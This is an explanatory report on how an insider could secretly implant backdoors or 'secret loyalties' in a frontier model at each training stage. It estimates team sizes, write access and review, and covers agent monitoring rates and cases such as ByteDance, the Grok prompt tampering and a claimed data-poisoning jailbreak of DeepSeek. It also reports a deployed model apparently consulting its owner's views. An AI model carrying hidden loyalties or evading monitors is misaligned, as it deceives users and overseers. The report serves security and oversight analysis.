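# Insider leverage and visibility at each stage of frontier model training

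## What are the stages of training, and what would an insider's implant be?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Its behavior depends on its weights, billions of numbers that developers tune by running the model on examples and shifting each number in the direction that would have improved the result. Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, get their weights in stages. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix (mid-training). They then train it on example prompts with the responses they want (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), pairs of better and worse responses (preference data), and finally its own scored attempts at tasks (reinforcement learning). They save copies of the weights along the way, called checkpoints, and choose one to release.

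People do all of this work or write the programs that do it. An insider is anyone with legitimate access to a developer's data, code, training systems or weights, including contractors and executives as well as engineers. An implant is a behavior that someone deliberately and secretly puts into a model during its development. An insider could try to add one at any stage, but the stages differ greatly in how many colleagues are nearby, what those colleagues check, and how much training remains.

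### The pipeline in order

Few developers publish enough to quantify the stages. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, because it releases its data and code along with its models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a model family from the collection of web pages to the final checkpoint. The figures below are for the larger version, which has 32 billion weights.

For pretraining, the Olmo team collected text from web pages, academic PDFs, code repositories and other sources, removed duplicates, filtered for quality, and drew a mix of about 6 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At each position in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but is not yet a dependable assistant.

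Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but changes the text. The Olmo team tried five candidate mixes, each with more mathematics, code and question answering than ordinary web text, and included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for later stages. They trained on the final mix twice with different random seeds and averaged the two sets of weights. A further run then taught the model to handle long documents. About two thirds of the data in that run came from the mid-training mix, so some mid-training text could affect the weights a second time.

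In SFT the model learns to imitate responses. People wrote very few of the responses used for Olmo. The team took prompts largely from existing public collections and generated many of the answers with other developers' models, including QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. In preference tuning the model learns from contrasts between responses. For each prompt, the team paired a response from a strong model with one from a much weaker model, treated the strong model's response as the better one, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make it more probable relative to the other.

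Reinforcement learning dispenses with model answers to copy. The model writes several responses to a prompt, and a grader (a program, a model or a person) scores each one. In Olmo's version, the training signal for response *i* in a group of *G* is its score minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G) / G

If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so training pushes the model toward the first two and away from the others with equal force. If all four score the same, the model has nothing to learn from them, and the team discards the group. Most of Olmo's graders were programs. One compared mathematical answers, another ran code against test cases, and another checked whether a response followed its instructions. A second language model graded open-ended chat.

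Choosing a checkpoint sounds like a last step, but in practice it recurs. The Olmo team trained several SFT candidates, compared them on benchmarks, put a set of informal questions to each (they call these "vibe tests"), and then merged two of them. Similar comparisons followed preference tuning. Ettinger and colleagues give these sizes and durations:

| Stage | What goes in | Size | Elapsed time |
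|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web pages, PDFs, code | 5.5 trillion tokens | about 44.5 days |
| Mid-training | Selected text, instructions, worked reasoning | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs | about 1.5 days |
| Long-context extension | Long documents plus mid-training text | 100 billion tokens | about 1 day |
| SFT | Prompts with responses | 2,253,916 examples | about 2 days |
| Preference tuning | Pairs of responses | 200,000 pairs | 18 hours per full set of trial runs, several days in practice |
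| Reinforcement learning | Prompts and graders | 104,869 prompts | about 5 days, later 21 more |

The order of the stages varies between models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of how later training changes open models, lists SFT, reinforcement learning, preference tuning and then a final alignment stage for Apertus 1.5, whereas Olmo does preference tuning before reinforcement learning. One Olmo variant skips SFT altogether. The timing of long-context training also varies. Ettinger and colleagues note that Llama 3.1's developers did it before mid-training and GLM 4.5's only after SFT. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), on a newer open model, lists the same sequence as Olmo, so more than one institute uses that sequence. The order matters for an implant because it determines how much training follows the stage at which the implant is inserted.

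It is hard to say how well these figures carry over to the largest laboratories, which publish less. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored 41 model releases on 24 points of pretraining disclosure. Releases with open data and code averaged 16.07 (OLMo 3 got 17), while releases that shared little beyond the weights averaged 5.19. Their audit left out closed-weight models. For companies more broadly, Stanford (2025) reported an average of 40 out of 100 on that year's transparency index, down from the year before. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives Google, OpenAI and xAI, among others, no points for basic information about the model itself. The Olmo numbers are therefore a better guide to proportions than to absolute size, and even the proportions may be off for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team continued that stage for 21 more days after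 its first release, and the scores had not levelled off when it ran out of computing time.

### A model that switches to Welsh

Suppose a model normally answers English prompts in English but replies in Welsh whenever the prompt contains the phrase "blue lantern". If an employee deliberately and secretly added this behavior, it is an implant. The phrase is its trigger, the input or circumstance that makes the behavior appear. Because the behavior appears only with the trigger, the implant is also a backdoor. If the employee produced it by adding or altering training examples, those examples are poisoned data.

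These definitions depend mostly on intent and secrecy. Conditional behavior is ordinary in language models, and a model that replies in Welsh to a question in Welsh is doing what its developers openly trained it to do. A model may also pick up an odd behavior from its data without anyone planning it, and this can look the same as an implant from the outside.

A trigger can be a contextual cue instead of a phrase. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on protecting models from secret modification, gives the example of signs that a coding model is working on government software. A broader cue makes the behavior appear more often in ordinary use, so someone is more likely to come across it before release.

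Researchers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test prompts containing the trigger that produce the implanted behavior. If 200 test prompts contain "blue lantern" and the model answers 180 of them in Welsh, the rate is 90 percent. A high rate is evidence of a backdoor only if the rate on prompts without the phrase is close to zero, because a model that answered everything in Welsh would score 100 percent.

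### Sabotage, subversion and loyalty

The Welsh switch benefits nobody, but the implants that worry security researchers have a purpose. Banerjee and Aarne divide these into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes a model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Subversion makes the model itself advance an attacker's interests. In the language example, a sabotaged model would have quietly become worse at English, and a subverted model would steer people who wanted to learn Welsh toward one school.

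Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect, since developers already measure performance. An accident during Olmo's development supports this view. In small mid-training tests, the team included the special markers that open and close a turn in a chat. The model began to emit those markers in its answers, so the scoring program could no longer read the answers, and the score on a school-mathematics benchmark fell from 49.43 to 0. A drop that large is obvious, but a slight loss of quality would be harder to detect because benchmark scores vary from run to run, and a loss that appeared only on a trigger would not show on an ordinary benchmark.

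Within subversion Banerjee and Aarne describe a range:

- Broad bias tilts the model's answers everywhere, for instance toward one government's political views. They consider this the least concerning form, because an evaluator can find it by asking enough questions on the subject. (Agreeing on what would count as neutral is another matter, as they admit.)
- A basic backdoor ties a particular behavior to a particular trigger, and can stay inactive through an entire evaluation. They regard this as already feasible.
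- A sophisticated secret loyalty has the model work for the attacker across many situations and choose its own moments, with no need for a trigger. They think current models lack the ability to scheme in this way but may acquire it soon.

Secret loyalty has more than one definition. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses a wider one, under which a model is secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. That actor, called the principal, might be a foreign state or an executive at the company that built the model. A preference that the developer documents openly does not count, however objectionable. The wider definition seems more useful for comparing stages of training because it covers loyalties with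 or without a fixed trigger and does not depend on judging whether a model is capable of scheming.

Banerjee and Aarne say that a basic backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty may arise by the same technical route, and that the main difference is how capable the model is. This is plausible but unproven as a general claim. The implanter of the Welsh switch chooses both the cue and the response, whereas the implanter of a loyalty to the language school chooses only whom to favor, and the model has to work out what would help the school in conversations that no training example covered. A capable model may know enough about schools and persuasion to do this with little instruction, but a high attack success rate on a fixed phrase does not show whether it would do so consistently.

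### What an insider has that an outsider lacks

Some implants don't need an insider. Developers draw much of their pretraining text from public sources, so an outsider can publish poisoned data and hope that it ends up in the training data. According to Banerjee and Aarne, the weakness of this approach is that the outsider cannot control whether the text survives filtering, whether the developer selects it, or whether it has the intended effect.

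Banerjee and Aarne say that commercial laboratories keep most post-training data (the material for SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning) private, so poisoning it generally requires inside access. They allow for exceptions, including public datasets and the feedback that users give on a model's replies. Olmo is a larger exception than most because its SFT set draws on several public collections, including 76,209 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Whether an attacker needs inside access therefore depends on where the developer gets its data.

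Staff may also have the advantage of knowing which sources the developer trusts, what the filters screen for and which datasets receive little attention. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that post-training data gets less rigorous vetting than pretraining data, because companies expect attacks from the public internet and may underestimate the threat from their own employees. They give no measurements to support this.

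Insiders also get faster feedback than outsiders. An outsider who poisons a web page may wait months for a release and can then examine only the finished model. Developers constantly learn how data changes a model's behavior. The Olmo team, for example, tested individual data sources in short training runs of 5 or 10 billion tokens and evaluated whole candidate mixes before choosing one. An employee with access to such results can tell whether a change had an effect, but colleagues can see the same results and may ask why it had that effect.

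Seniority changes what an insider can do. Banerjee and Aarne point out that executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the review of their own actions. Junior researchers and engineers lack that authority, but they work directly with data and weights, and their routine changes attract less notice than an executive's would. Banerjee and Aarne rate insiders as a moderately likely source of attacks, behind nation-states, but note that the two overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. An intruder with stolen credentials would gain much of the same access without strictly being an insider.

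### People, review, persistence and leverage

The stages can be compared on four quantities, the first of which is the number of people who can change the model at each stage. A larger number means more potential insiders, though it may also mean more witnesses.

Review is whatever checking a change receives before it reaches the released model. Review and the number of people nearby largely determine visibility, the likelihood that colleagues, tools or records will reveal a change at the time or later. How well review works depends heavily on what the reviewers are looking for. When the Olmo team searched its mid-training data for benchmark questions, it found complete test sets inside datasets that other groups had published, and removed them. The search worked because the team had the text of the benchmarks to compare against, but a reviewer looking for an unknown trigger has no such text.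 Where searches fail, provenance, a record of where data or weights came from and who changed them, can help an investigator trace a suspicious behavior to a dataset and a person.

Persistence is whether an implant survives the training that follows it. In Olmo's pipeline, a Welsh switch implanted in pretraining would have to survive mid-training, long-context extension, SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning. One implanted during reinforcement learning would go through no later training stage, only the evaluations and the choice of checkpoint.

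Leverage is how much lasting influence on the released model one person can gain from a given amount of access and effort. It is the hardest of the four to estimate, and the dataset sizes in the table are only a partial guide. A thousand examples would make up about 0.04 percent of Olmo's SFT set, 0.5 percent of its preference pairs and nearly 1 percent of its reinforcement-learning prompts. But share may be the wrong measure, since Banerjee and Aarne cite a pretraining experiment in which the same small number of documents was enough for models of very different sizes. Share also misses changes that involve no examples. A grader scores every response in its domain, so editing it affects all of those prompts, and a person who can substitute one checkpoint for another need not touch the training data.

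## How many people can change the model at each stage?

Judging by the contributor lists that developers publish, a stage of training can involve as few as four people in a small research collaboration or nearly 70 at a large company. The lists do not show how many people have accounts that can alter the data, code or weights. That number matters more for insider risk, and it may be much larger or smaller.

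### Contributors, write access and readers

Suppose somebody has added the Welsh switch to a set of SFT examples. The contributors are the people whose job is to build that set. The people with write access have accounts that can alter the examples, the code that assembles them or the resulting weights. The readers are whoever looks at this change before the model trains on it.

Contributors, people who can edit the data, and people who read it are only partly the same people. A researcher who designs evaluations may be a contributor but have no permission to edit the data, while an engineer who administers the storage system may be able to edit all of it but never have read an SFT example. Readers are probably the smallest group. One or two colleagues may read a change to a program, and they do so more reliably where a rule requires a second person's approval. But nobody can read a few hundred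 thousand new examples line by line, so a colleague is more likely to see a sample or a summary.

Write access determines how many people could insert an implant. Whether anyone notices at the time depends largely on the number of readers. Contributors matter because they know what the data normally looks like, and almost all the published evidence is about them.

### What the contributor lists show

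Several technical reports from 2025 and 2026 credit people by stage. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) comes from a small Japanese collaboration, and *Apertus* (2025) from a larger academic consortium. *K2-V2* (2025) and its successor, *K2-Horizon* (2026), come from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The table counts distinct names in each group. A dash means there is no separate count.

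| Group | *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* | *K2-V2* | *K2-Horizon* | *Apertus* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 6 | 12 | 11 | 25 |
| Mid-training data | 6 | 7 | 17 | – |
| Post-training | 4 | 8 (SFT only) | 30 (data only) | 35 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 9 | – | – |

Pretraining uses by far the most text, but more people worked on post-training in two of the four projects. Between the two K2 reports, published less than a year apart, the pretraining-data group stayed about the same size while the groups for later stages grew severalfold. Some of that growth comes from a change in how the groups are labeled, since the earlier list covers only SFT and the later one covers data for six models.

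A large company can put many more people on one stage. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists 68 names under pretraining data alone.

The lists also show how often the same people appear at several stages. In LLM-jp-4, one person appears in ten of the eleven categories. That person is the only one credited with post-training methodology and one of two credited with evaluation methodology. All nine people on K2-V2's evaluation list also worked on the model's data or SFT. This overlap is normal in a small team and doesn't suggest anything improper, but it means the people who made the data also helped judge the result. Apertus had more separation, with only three of its 35 post-training contributors also listed under pretraining data.

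These lists all give credit, and they are an imperfect record even of who did the work. *K2-V2* names 15 further contributors without assigning them to any stage, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* warns that many contributions spanned several parts of the project.

For a leading closed model, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) credits about 364 people, grouped by team rather than by training stage. The teams closest to training total 185 people, with 22 "foundational contributors", 76 in research and 87 in scaling. Another 33 worked on safety systems and 127 on deployment, and 19 are listed under executive leadership. The credits don't show how many of the 185 worked on pretraining and how many on later stages.

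The technical core of the work may need far fewer people. In April 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed GPT-4.5 with some of the engineers who built it. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*, he recalled that GPT-4 had taken "hundreds of people, almost all of OpenAI's effort", and asked what rebuilding it would take. Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of GPT-4.5's pretraining, said five to ten people.

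Paino estimated how many skilled people the job would need, given everything OpenAI had built since the original run. The figure does not measure how many accounts had access to that run. If the estimate is roughly right, each member of such a team would influence a large part of the model, and few colleagues would understand the work well enough to question it.

### A worked example from K2-Horizon

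*K2-Horizon* gives enough detail to set headcounts beside quantities of data. The team's largest model trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining, about 1.9 trillion in mid-training and about 330 billion in SFT. Dividing by the number of people credited with each stage's data gives:

- pretraining: 15.1 trillion / 11, or about 1.4 trillion tokens per person
- mid-training: 1.9 trillion / 17, or about 110 billion tokens per person
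- SFT: 330 billion / 30, or 11 billion tokens per person

The last figure is too low if some of the 30 worked only on reinforcement learning. At 250 words a minute and eight hours a day, one person would need well over 200 years to read 11 billion tokens. Post-training has more people per token, but still far too few to read all the data. At every stage, then, people mostly write programs that produce and filter the data, and look at samples of the output.

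The three lists have 58 entries but only 35 different people. Seven people appear on all three lists, nine on two and 19 on one. Thirty of the 35 worked on post-training data and 11 on pretraining data.

A simple formula shows how the risk grows with the size of a group. If each person has the same independent probability *p* of being malicious, the chance that a group of *n* people contains at least one is

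1 − (1 − p)^n

If *p* is 1 percent, a value chosen only for illustration, the chance is about 10 percent for the pretraining-data group, 16 percent for mid-training and 26 percent for post-training. The formula doesn't account for colleagues who might notice, which they can do only if they look at one another's work.

People who can see changes to the training data may not look very often. The K2 team describes about a dozen separate data projects for mid-training and post-training, including search, browser use and file manipulation. It also trained five copies of the largest model by reinforcement learning, each for a different domain, and then merged their weights. If 30 people were split evenly across a dozen projects, two or three would know each project well, so the number of people likely to notice a particular edit could be closer to two than to 30. The report does not say how the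 work was actually divided, who could write to each dataset or who read the changes.

### Write access at a large laboratory

The smaller projects allow a crude estimate of team sizes for the later stages at a large company. In reports that list mid-training data contributors separately, that group is 0.6 to 1.5 times the size of the pretraining-data group. Multiplying NVIDIA's 68 names by those ratios gives roughly 40 to 105 people. For post-training, the ratios run from 0.7 to 2.7, which gives roughly 45 to 185 people. The top of that range equals the combined number of foundational, research and scaling contributors to GPT-4.5, so it is probably too high for a project of that kind, although teams may have grown since.

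These estimates differ in quality:

- **Pretraining.** The figure of about 70 is a direct count of contributors, but it comes from one company and leaves out people who worked only on training software.
- **Mid-training.** The estimate rests on three small teams, two of them from the same institute.
- **SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning.** The lists mostly combine these, so 45 to 185 is a range for all of them together. There is no good basis for splitting it.
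- **Choice of checkpoint.** None of these reports counts the people who make the choice. The seven and nine evaluators in the table are the nearest substitute. The number of people able to overwrite a saved copy depends on storage permissions and could be larger or smaller.

All of these figures are estimates of the number of contributors. The number of people with write access could be much higher or lower, and the contributor lists don't show how many staff have access to the weights.

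Some evidence about access comes from a Reuters investigation that The Indian Express carried in November 2026, the month after an OpenAI engineer was arrested. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that anyone there with access to its code could see details of many company projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. This was possible because OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

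OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It also said that the shared repository does not contain all of its code or critical details of its models, including their weights.

Both statements can be true, because the account mainly concerns who could read the code, not who could change it. A company can let every engineer see a file while allowing only a few to approve edits to it. Wide read access still gives more employees knowledge of filters and checks that outsiders lack.

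One part of the account is more relevant to write access. Three people said that OpenAI employees often modified internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers stress-test new models, and that nobody consistently tested those changes for security problems. OpenAI said it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one person, OpenAI also reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August 2026 to improve its security infrastructure.

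Outsiders can also gain access by stealing employees' accounts, so a count of employees may be too low. The security firm Hacktron AI said three of its researchers broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees in July 2026 and reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI said it had taken steps to make similar attacks less likely.

### Vendors and annotators

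Contributor lists largely leave out contractors. GPT-4.5's training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which annotators compare or rate a model's responses, but OpenAI's contributor list has no category for annotators or for any company that employed them. Without figures from developers or vendors, any headcount of annotators would be a guess.

An annotator typically controls only the examples assigned to them. If 100 people split the labeling of a set the size of Olmo's 200,000 preference pairs equally, each would decide 2,000, or 1 percent. The vendor employee who assembles the finished delivery and the laboratory employee who imports it could each alter far more. Annotators may therefore be the largest group of insiders in post-training and have the least individual influence. The laboratory knows less about them than about its own staff because the vendor hires them.

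Text written by models reduces the need for annotators. Olmo's SFT set relied heavily on such text. *K2-Horizon* describes about 10 trillion tokens of it in pretraining, and OpenAI said that it trained GPT-4.5 partly with data derived from smaller models. This shifts influence from the many people who would have written examples to the few who choose the generating model and maintain the program that runs it. A flaw in that program can affect a lot of text. If another company built the generating model, that company also gains some influence over the result, even though its staff have no accounts at the laboratory.

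### Executives and engineers

An executive who normally has no write access may still be able to obtain it. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about this when capabilities jump suddenly, because the temptation to control a much more powerful system would then be greatest and the company's internal checks might not have caught up. They cite Theranos, Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests and Enron as evidence that concentrated power without accountability is dangerous. None of those cases involved training a model, so they are relevant to whether leaders can defeat a company's internal checks but not to whether an executive could produce a working implant.

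An executive who lacks the technical skill or an account on the training system needs help from someone else, such as an engineer who makes the change or an administrator who grants an exception. Either person could refuse or report the request, though refusing one's own chief executive is hard. An engineer who already works on the data doesn't need this help.

Executives therefore belong in a separate column of the headcount. The 19 people OpenAI lists under executive leadership should not be added to the number with write access to GPT-4.5. Some of them could probably have obtained that access, but a record of permissions at any one moment would not show this.

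### When agents write the changes

Headcounts are a poorer guide now that laboratories also use AI agents, models that carry out long tasks such as writing code and running experiments. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what the laboratories report about their own use of agents. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code merged into its codebase as of November 2026, and that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time in August. OpenAI's research organization reported 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. The companies chose these measures themselves and reported them voluntarily, so the figures are better for showing the direction of change than for comparing companies.

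AI agents are now used in most of the stages. They write research code, generate and filter pretraining data, and supply scores during reinforcement learning, according to Pistillo and colleagues. A single employee can therefore have many more changes in progress than before, including in parts of the system they could not have edited competently alone. The number of people with write access may stay the same even as each of them becomes able to change more.

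The number of human readers has not kept pace with agent activity. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000. Since the monitors flag one or two transcripts per thousand, Pistillo and colleagues infer that agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. They also infer from OpenAI's reporting that 0.001 to 0.01 percent of internal coding sessions by agents went to a person for review.

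These percentages measure the monitoring of agents for bad behavior, not how often a colleague reads code before it enters the codebase. An engineer might carefully check an agent's finished work even if no safety reviewer opens the transcript. The report gives no comparable reading rate for merged code, but it quotes a laboratory's admission that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. This suggests that reading a change is becoming a less reliable sign of understanding it.

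Models now do some of the code review. Latent Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* quotes an OpenAI speaker on an automatic code reviewer that the company first released internally. The speaker said it found problems that some of the company's best reviewers would have missed without hours of thought, and that employees were upset when it broke because they had lost a "safety net". An automatic reviewer can read every change, which no team of people could do. But the account concerns ordinary software faults, so its users' praise is weak evidence that such a reviewer would recognize an implant in a dataset or a grader.

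Agents leave more evidence than people. An engineer who edits a file by hand may leave little more than the edit and a login record, while an agent's transcript can preserve the engineer's request and each step the agent took. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, although the run continued for another two and a half hours. Monitoring coverage is incomplete, however. Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform, and OpenAI says it monitors most, but not all, deployment settings. Apollo Research has tested both companies' automatic monitors by planting failures in real agent transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues, who work there, know of no published test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

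Agents may also weaken the check that comes from executives needing help. An executive could give an instruction to an agent instead of having to persuade an engineer, who might refuse or report it. A transcript would still record the instruction, unless the executive could also switch off the logging.

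## Has anyone inside a laboratory tampered with a model?

None of the best-known cases of insider misconduct at AI companies involves an employee confirmed to have implanted a triggered behavior in a frontier model. The closest cases are at ByteDance, which accused an intern of interfering with training jobs, and xAI, which reported unauthorized changes to the instructions given to its chatbot Grok. The criminal cases against employees of OpenAI and Google concern a hidden recorder and stolen documents. Banerjee and Aarne maintain that attacks on the integrity of models are already happening, but their example involves an outsider and relies on that person's own account.

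### Why the absence of reports is weak evidence

The public learns of an implant only if someone discovers it and the discovery is then disclosed. Discovery is hard because months of ordinary use may never include a backdoor's trigger. Banerjee and Aarne add that security tools can flag a change to conventional software, whereas poisoned data leaves no obvious trace in the finished model. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can already train proof-of-concept loyalties into open-weight models that evade black-box audits, which examine only a model's inputs and outputs. A developer who found an implanted behavior might also mistake it for a training error.

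Disclosure is mostly up to the company. ByteDance dismissed its intern in August 2024 but confirmed this publicly only in October, after rumors had spread on Chinese social media. A laboratory that found an implant before release could retrain the model, dismiss the employee and tell nobody outside the company.

A small calculation shows how little the lack of reports should change anyone's mind. Let *d* be the chance that someone discovers an implant and *q* the chance that a discovery becomes public. The chance that an existing implant stays out of the news is then

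1 − d × q

Suppose *d* is 20 percent and *q* is 50 percent (both numbers are invented). An implant would then go unreported 90 percent of the time. Someone who initially saw a 10 percent chance that a particular model contained one should lower that estimate to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9 percent, after hearing no report. If *d* and *q* were both 90 percent, the estimate would fall to about 2 percent. Nobody has good estimates of either number for frontier models, but the reasons above suggest that *d* is low for a narrow backdoor.

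The lack of reports is better evidence against crude tampering that shows up in many conversations than against a planted behavior with a rare trigger, because the crude kind is probably more likely to be discovered and reported.

### The ByteDance intern

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, said in a statement on its own news service that the intern "maliciously interfered" with training tasks in a research project, as quoted in Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training*. The project belonged to the commercial technology team, which works on advertising technology, according to Chen's *ByteDance terminates intern for sabotaging project, dismisses reports on losses* in the South China Morning Post. ByteDance also informed the intern's university and industry associations.

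The ByteDance case is hard to assign to any stage of frontier model training. Digital Watch's *ByteDance fires intern for disrupting AI training* reports that, according to the company, the interference did not affect its large language models or commercial operations. It is unclear exactly what the intern altered, who first noticed, or how long the interference lasted.

The size of the damage is also in dispute. Online accounts put it above $10 million and said the affected training system had thousands of specialized processors. ByteDance denied both claims. *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’* (Rogelberg, 2024) nevertheless gives the $10 million as fact in its headline.

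Almost everything known about the case comes from ByteDance, which had reasons both to blame one person and to play down the harm. Its accusation is weaker evidence than a court's finding would be. If the accusation is accurate, the intern committed sabotage in Banerjee and Aarne's sense, since ByteDance described disruption rather than an attempt to make a model behave in some chosen way. Colleagues have a fair chance of noticing this kind of sabotage because they need their training jobs to work. An employee adding the Welsh switch, however, would want every job to finish normally and every benchmark score to look right.

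### The changes to Grok's instructions

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to users of the social network X, including users who had asked about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes one exchange in which a baseball podcast's account had asked for a player's statistics. The behavior lasted a few hours.

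xAI, the company that makes Grok, explained that at about 3:15 that morning someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot that answers users on X. This prompt, usually called a system prompt, is a set of written instructions that the model receives along with each user's message. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI said that this violated its policies and that it had reversed the change, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

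So the change came after training, and the weights stayed the same. It was not an implant as this report defines the term, because nobody put the behavior into the model during its development. A company can undo a prompt edit by restoring the previous text, and anyone who opens the file can read the edited instructions. To remove an implant from the weights, the company would have to train the model further, or work out which earlier checkpoints were clean and go back to one.

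The episode is more informative about review. xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing code review process for prompt changes. The company promised more checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an employee was responsible. But Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* pointed out that xAI did not say what had happened to the people involved. Without knowing who made the change, it is hard to tell whether a determined insider defeated the review or a senior person simply bypassed it.

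The Decoder (2025) noted that xAI had also blamed an unauthorized modification for an earlier incident, in February. Around the time of the May 14 change, Grok also questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. When The Decoder first reported this, xAI had not said whether the change was the cause. Outsiders therefore could not immediately tell which odd answers came from the tampering, even though the prompt was short and readable.

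Users noticed the May change quickly because it affected answers to unrelated questions in front of a large public audience. xAI's public explanation followed within about two days. This timeline is a poor guide to how long a backdoor would go unnoticed, since a backdoor would leave nearly all of those conversations unchanged.

One of xAI's remedies was to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a passage of its statement quoted by IT-Online, the company invited the public to review every change. This makes later edits to the published text easy to see, but outsiders still have to trust that the company runs the text it publishes. The remedy also has no close equivalent for training. A developer could publish its model's weights, but nobody can read billions of numbers for a political instruction the way they can read a prompt.

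### Two cases with missing evidence

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The paper's summary of the case doesn't name the model or the person, but the description fits Grok, which users in 2025 saw looking up the opinions of Elon Musk, xAI's founder.

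It is not established whether anyone intended this. An employee or executive could have trained the model to defer to Musk, or written an instruction telling it to. It could also have happened without anyone intending it, because a model that has learned who made it and can search the web might treat its owner's opinions as relevant when a user asks what it thinks. Records of the training data, graders and prompts might settle the matter, but watching the model answer more questions would not, since both explanations predict much the same behavior.

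The answer also depends on whether the definition requires intent. An implant requires it, but the position paper's definition of secret loyalty does not, so consulting Musk's views could qualify as a secret loyalty if it tilted the answers in his favor and nobody had disclosed it. The evidence shows that a commercial model can behave as if it had a loyalty, but not that an insider gave it one.

The second case concerns DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. Banerjee and Aarne write that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, that DeepSeek trained on it, and that users could then bypass the model's safety guardrails. If this is right, an outsider working alone used training data to plant a triggered behavior in a leading model.

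Banerjee and Aarne state this as fact, but they cite a post that Pliny co-wrote, so the result is self-reported. The hard part to prove is the link between the text and the behavior. Someone would have to show that the text was in DeepSeek's training data, which DeepSeek is best placed to check, and rule out other explanations. For example, the same prompt might work on comparable models that never saw the text, or the model might have found the text through a web search while answering. Until someone does both, the claim is little more than a reason to test public data carefully. It also has little bearing on insiders, because the method Pliny describes needed no access to DeepSeek.

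### The criminal cases are about secrets

On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications (US Department of Justice, *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). According to the criminal complaint, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder around September 30, about two days after it was installed, in a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room. The complaint also says that people often discussed confidential research and strategy in that room, and that the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there.

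OpenAI said it had used its own models to help identify the device and its origin. In a statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), the company also said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Neither the charge nor the statement suggests that he altered a model.

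The allegations remain unproven, and he has pleaded not guilty. The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) reported in November that a judge had released him on a $1 million bond and that a trial was expected in January. Prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) dates the hearing to December 3.

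The motive is also unclear. *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, an AFP report in The Standard, notes that the complaint does not allege spying for a government. In a later filing, prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly tried to recruit the engineer for an AI project. They left open whether the engineer wanted to help a foreign government, improve his own business prospects, or both, and said more serious charges might follow.

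On January 29, 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. *When Trusted Access Becomes A Threat* (McConnell, 2026), written for the law firm BakerHostetler, summarizes the evidence. Ding moved more than 1,000 files out of Google's systems, with uploads to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described the processors, networking and other infrastructure that Google uses to train and run large models. While still at Google, Ding became involved with technology companies in China and later founded one.

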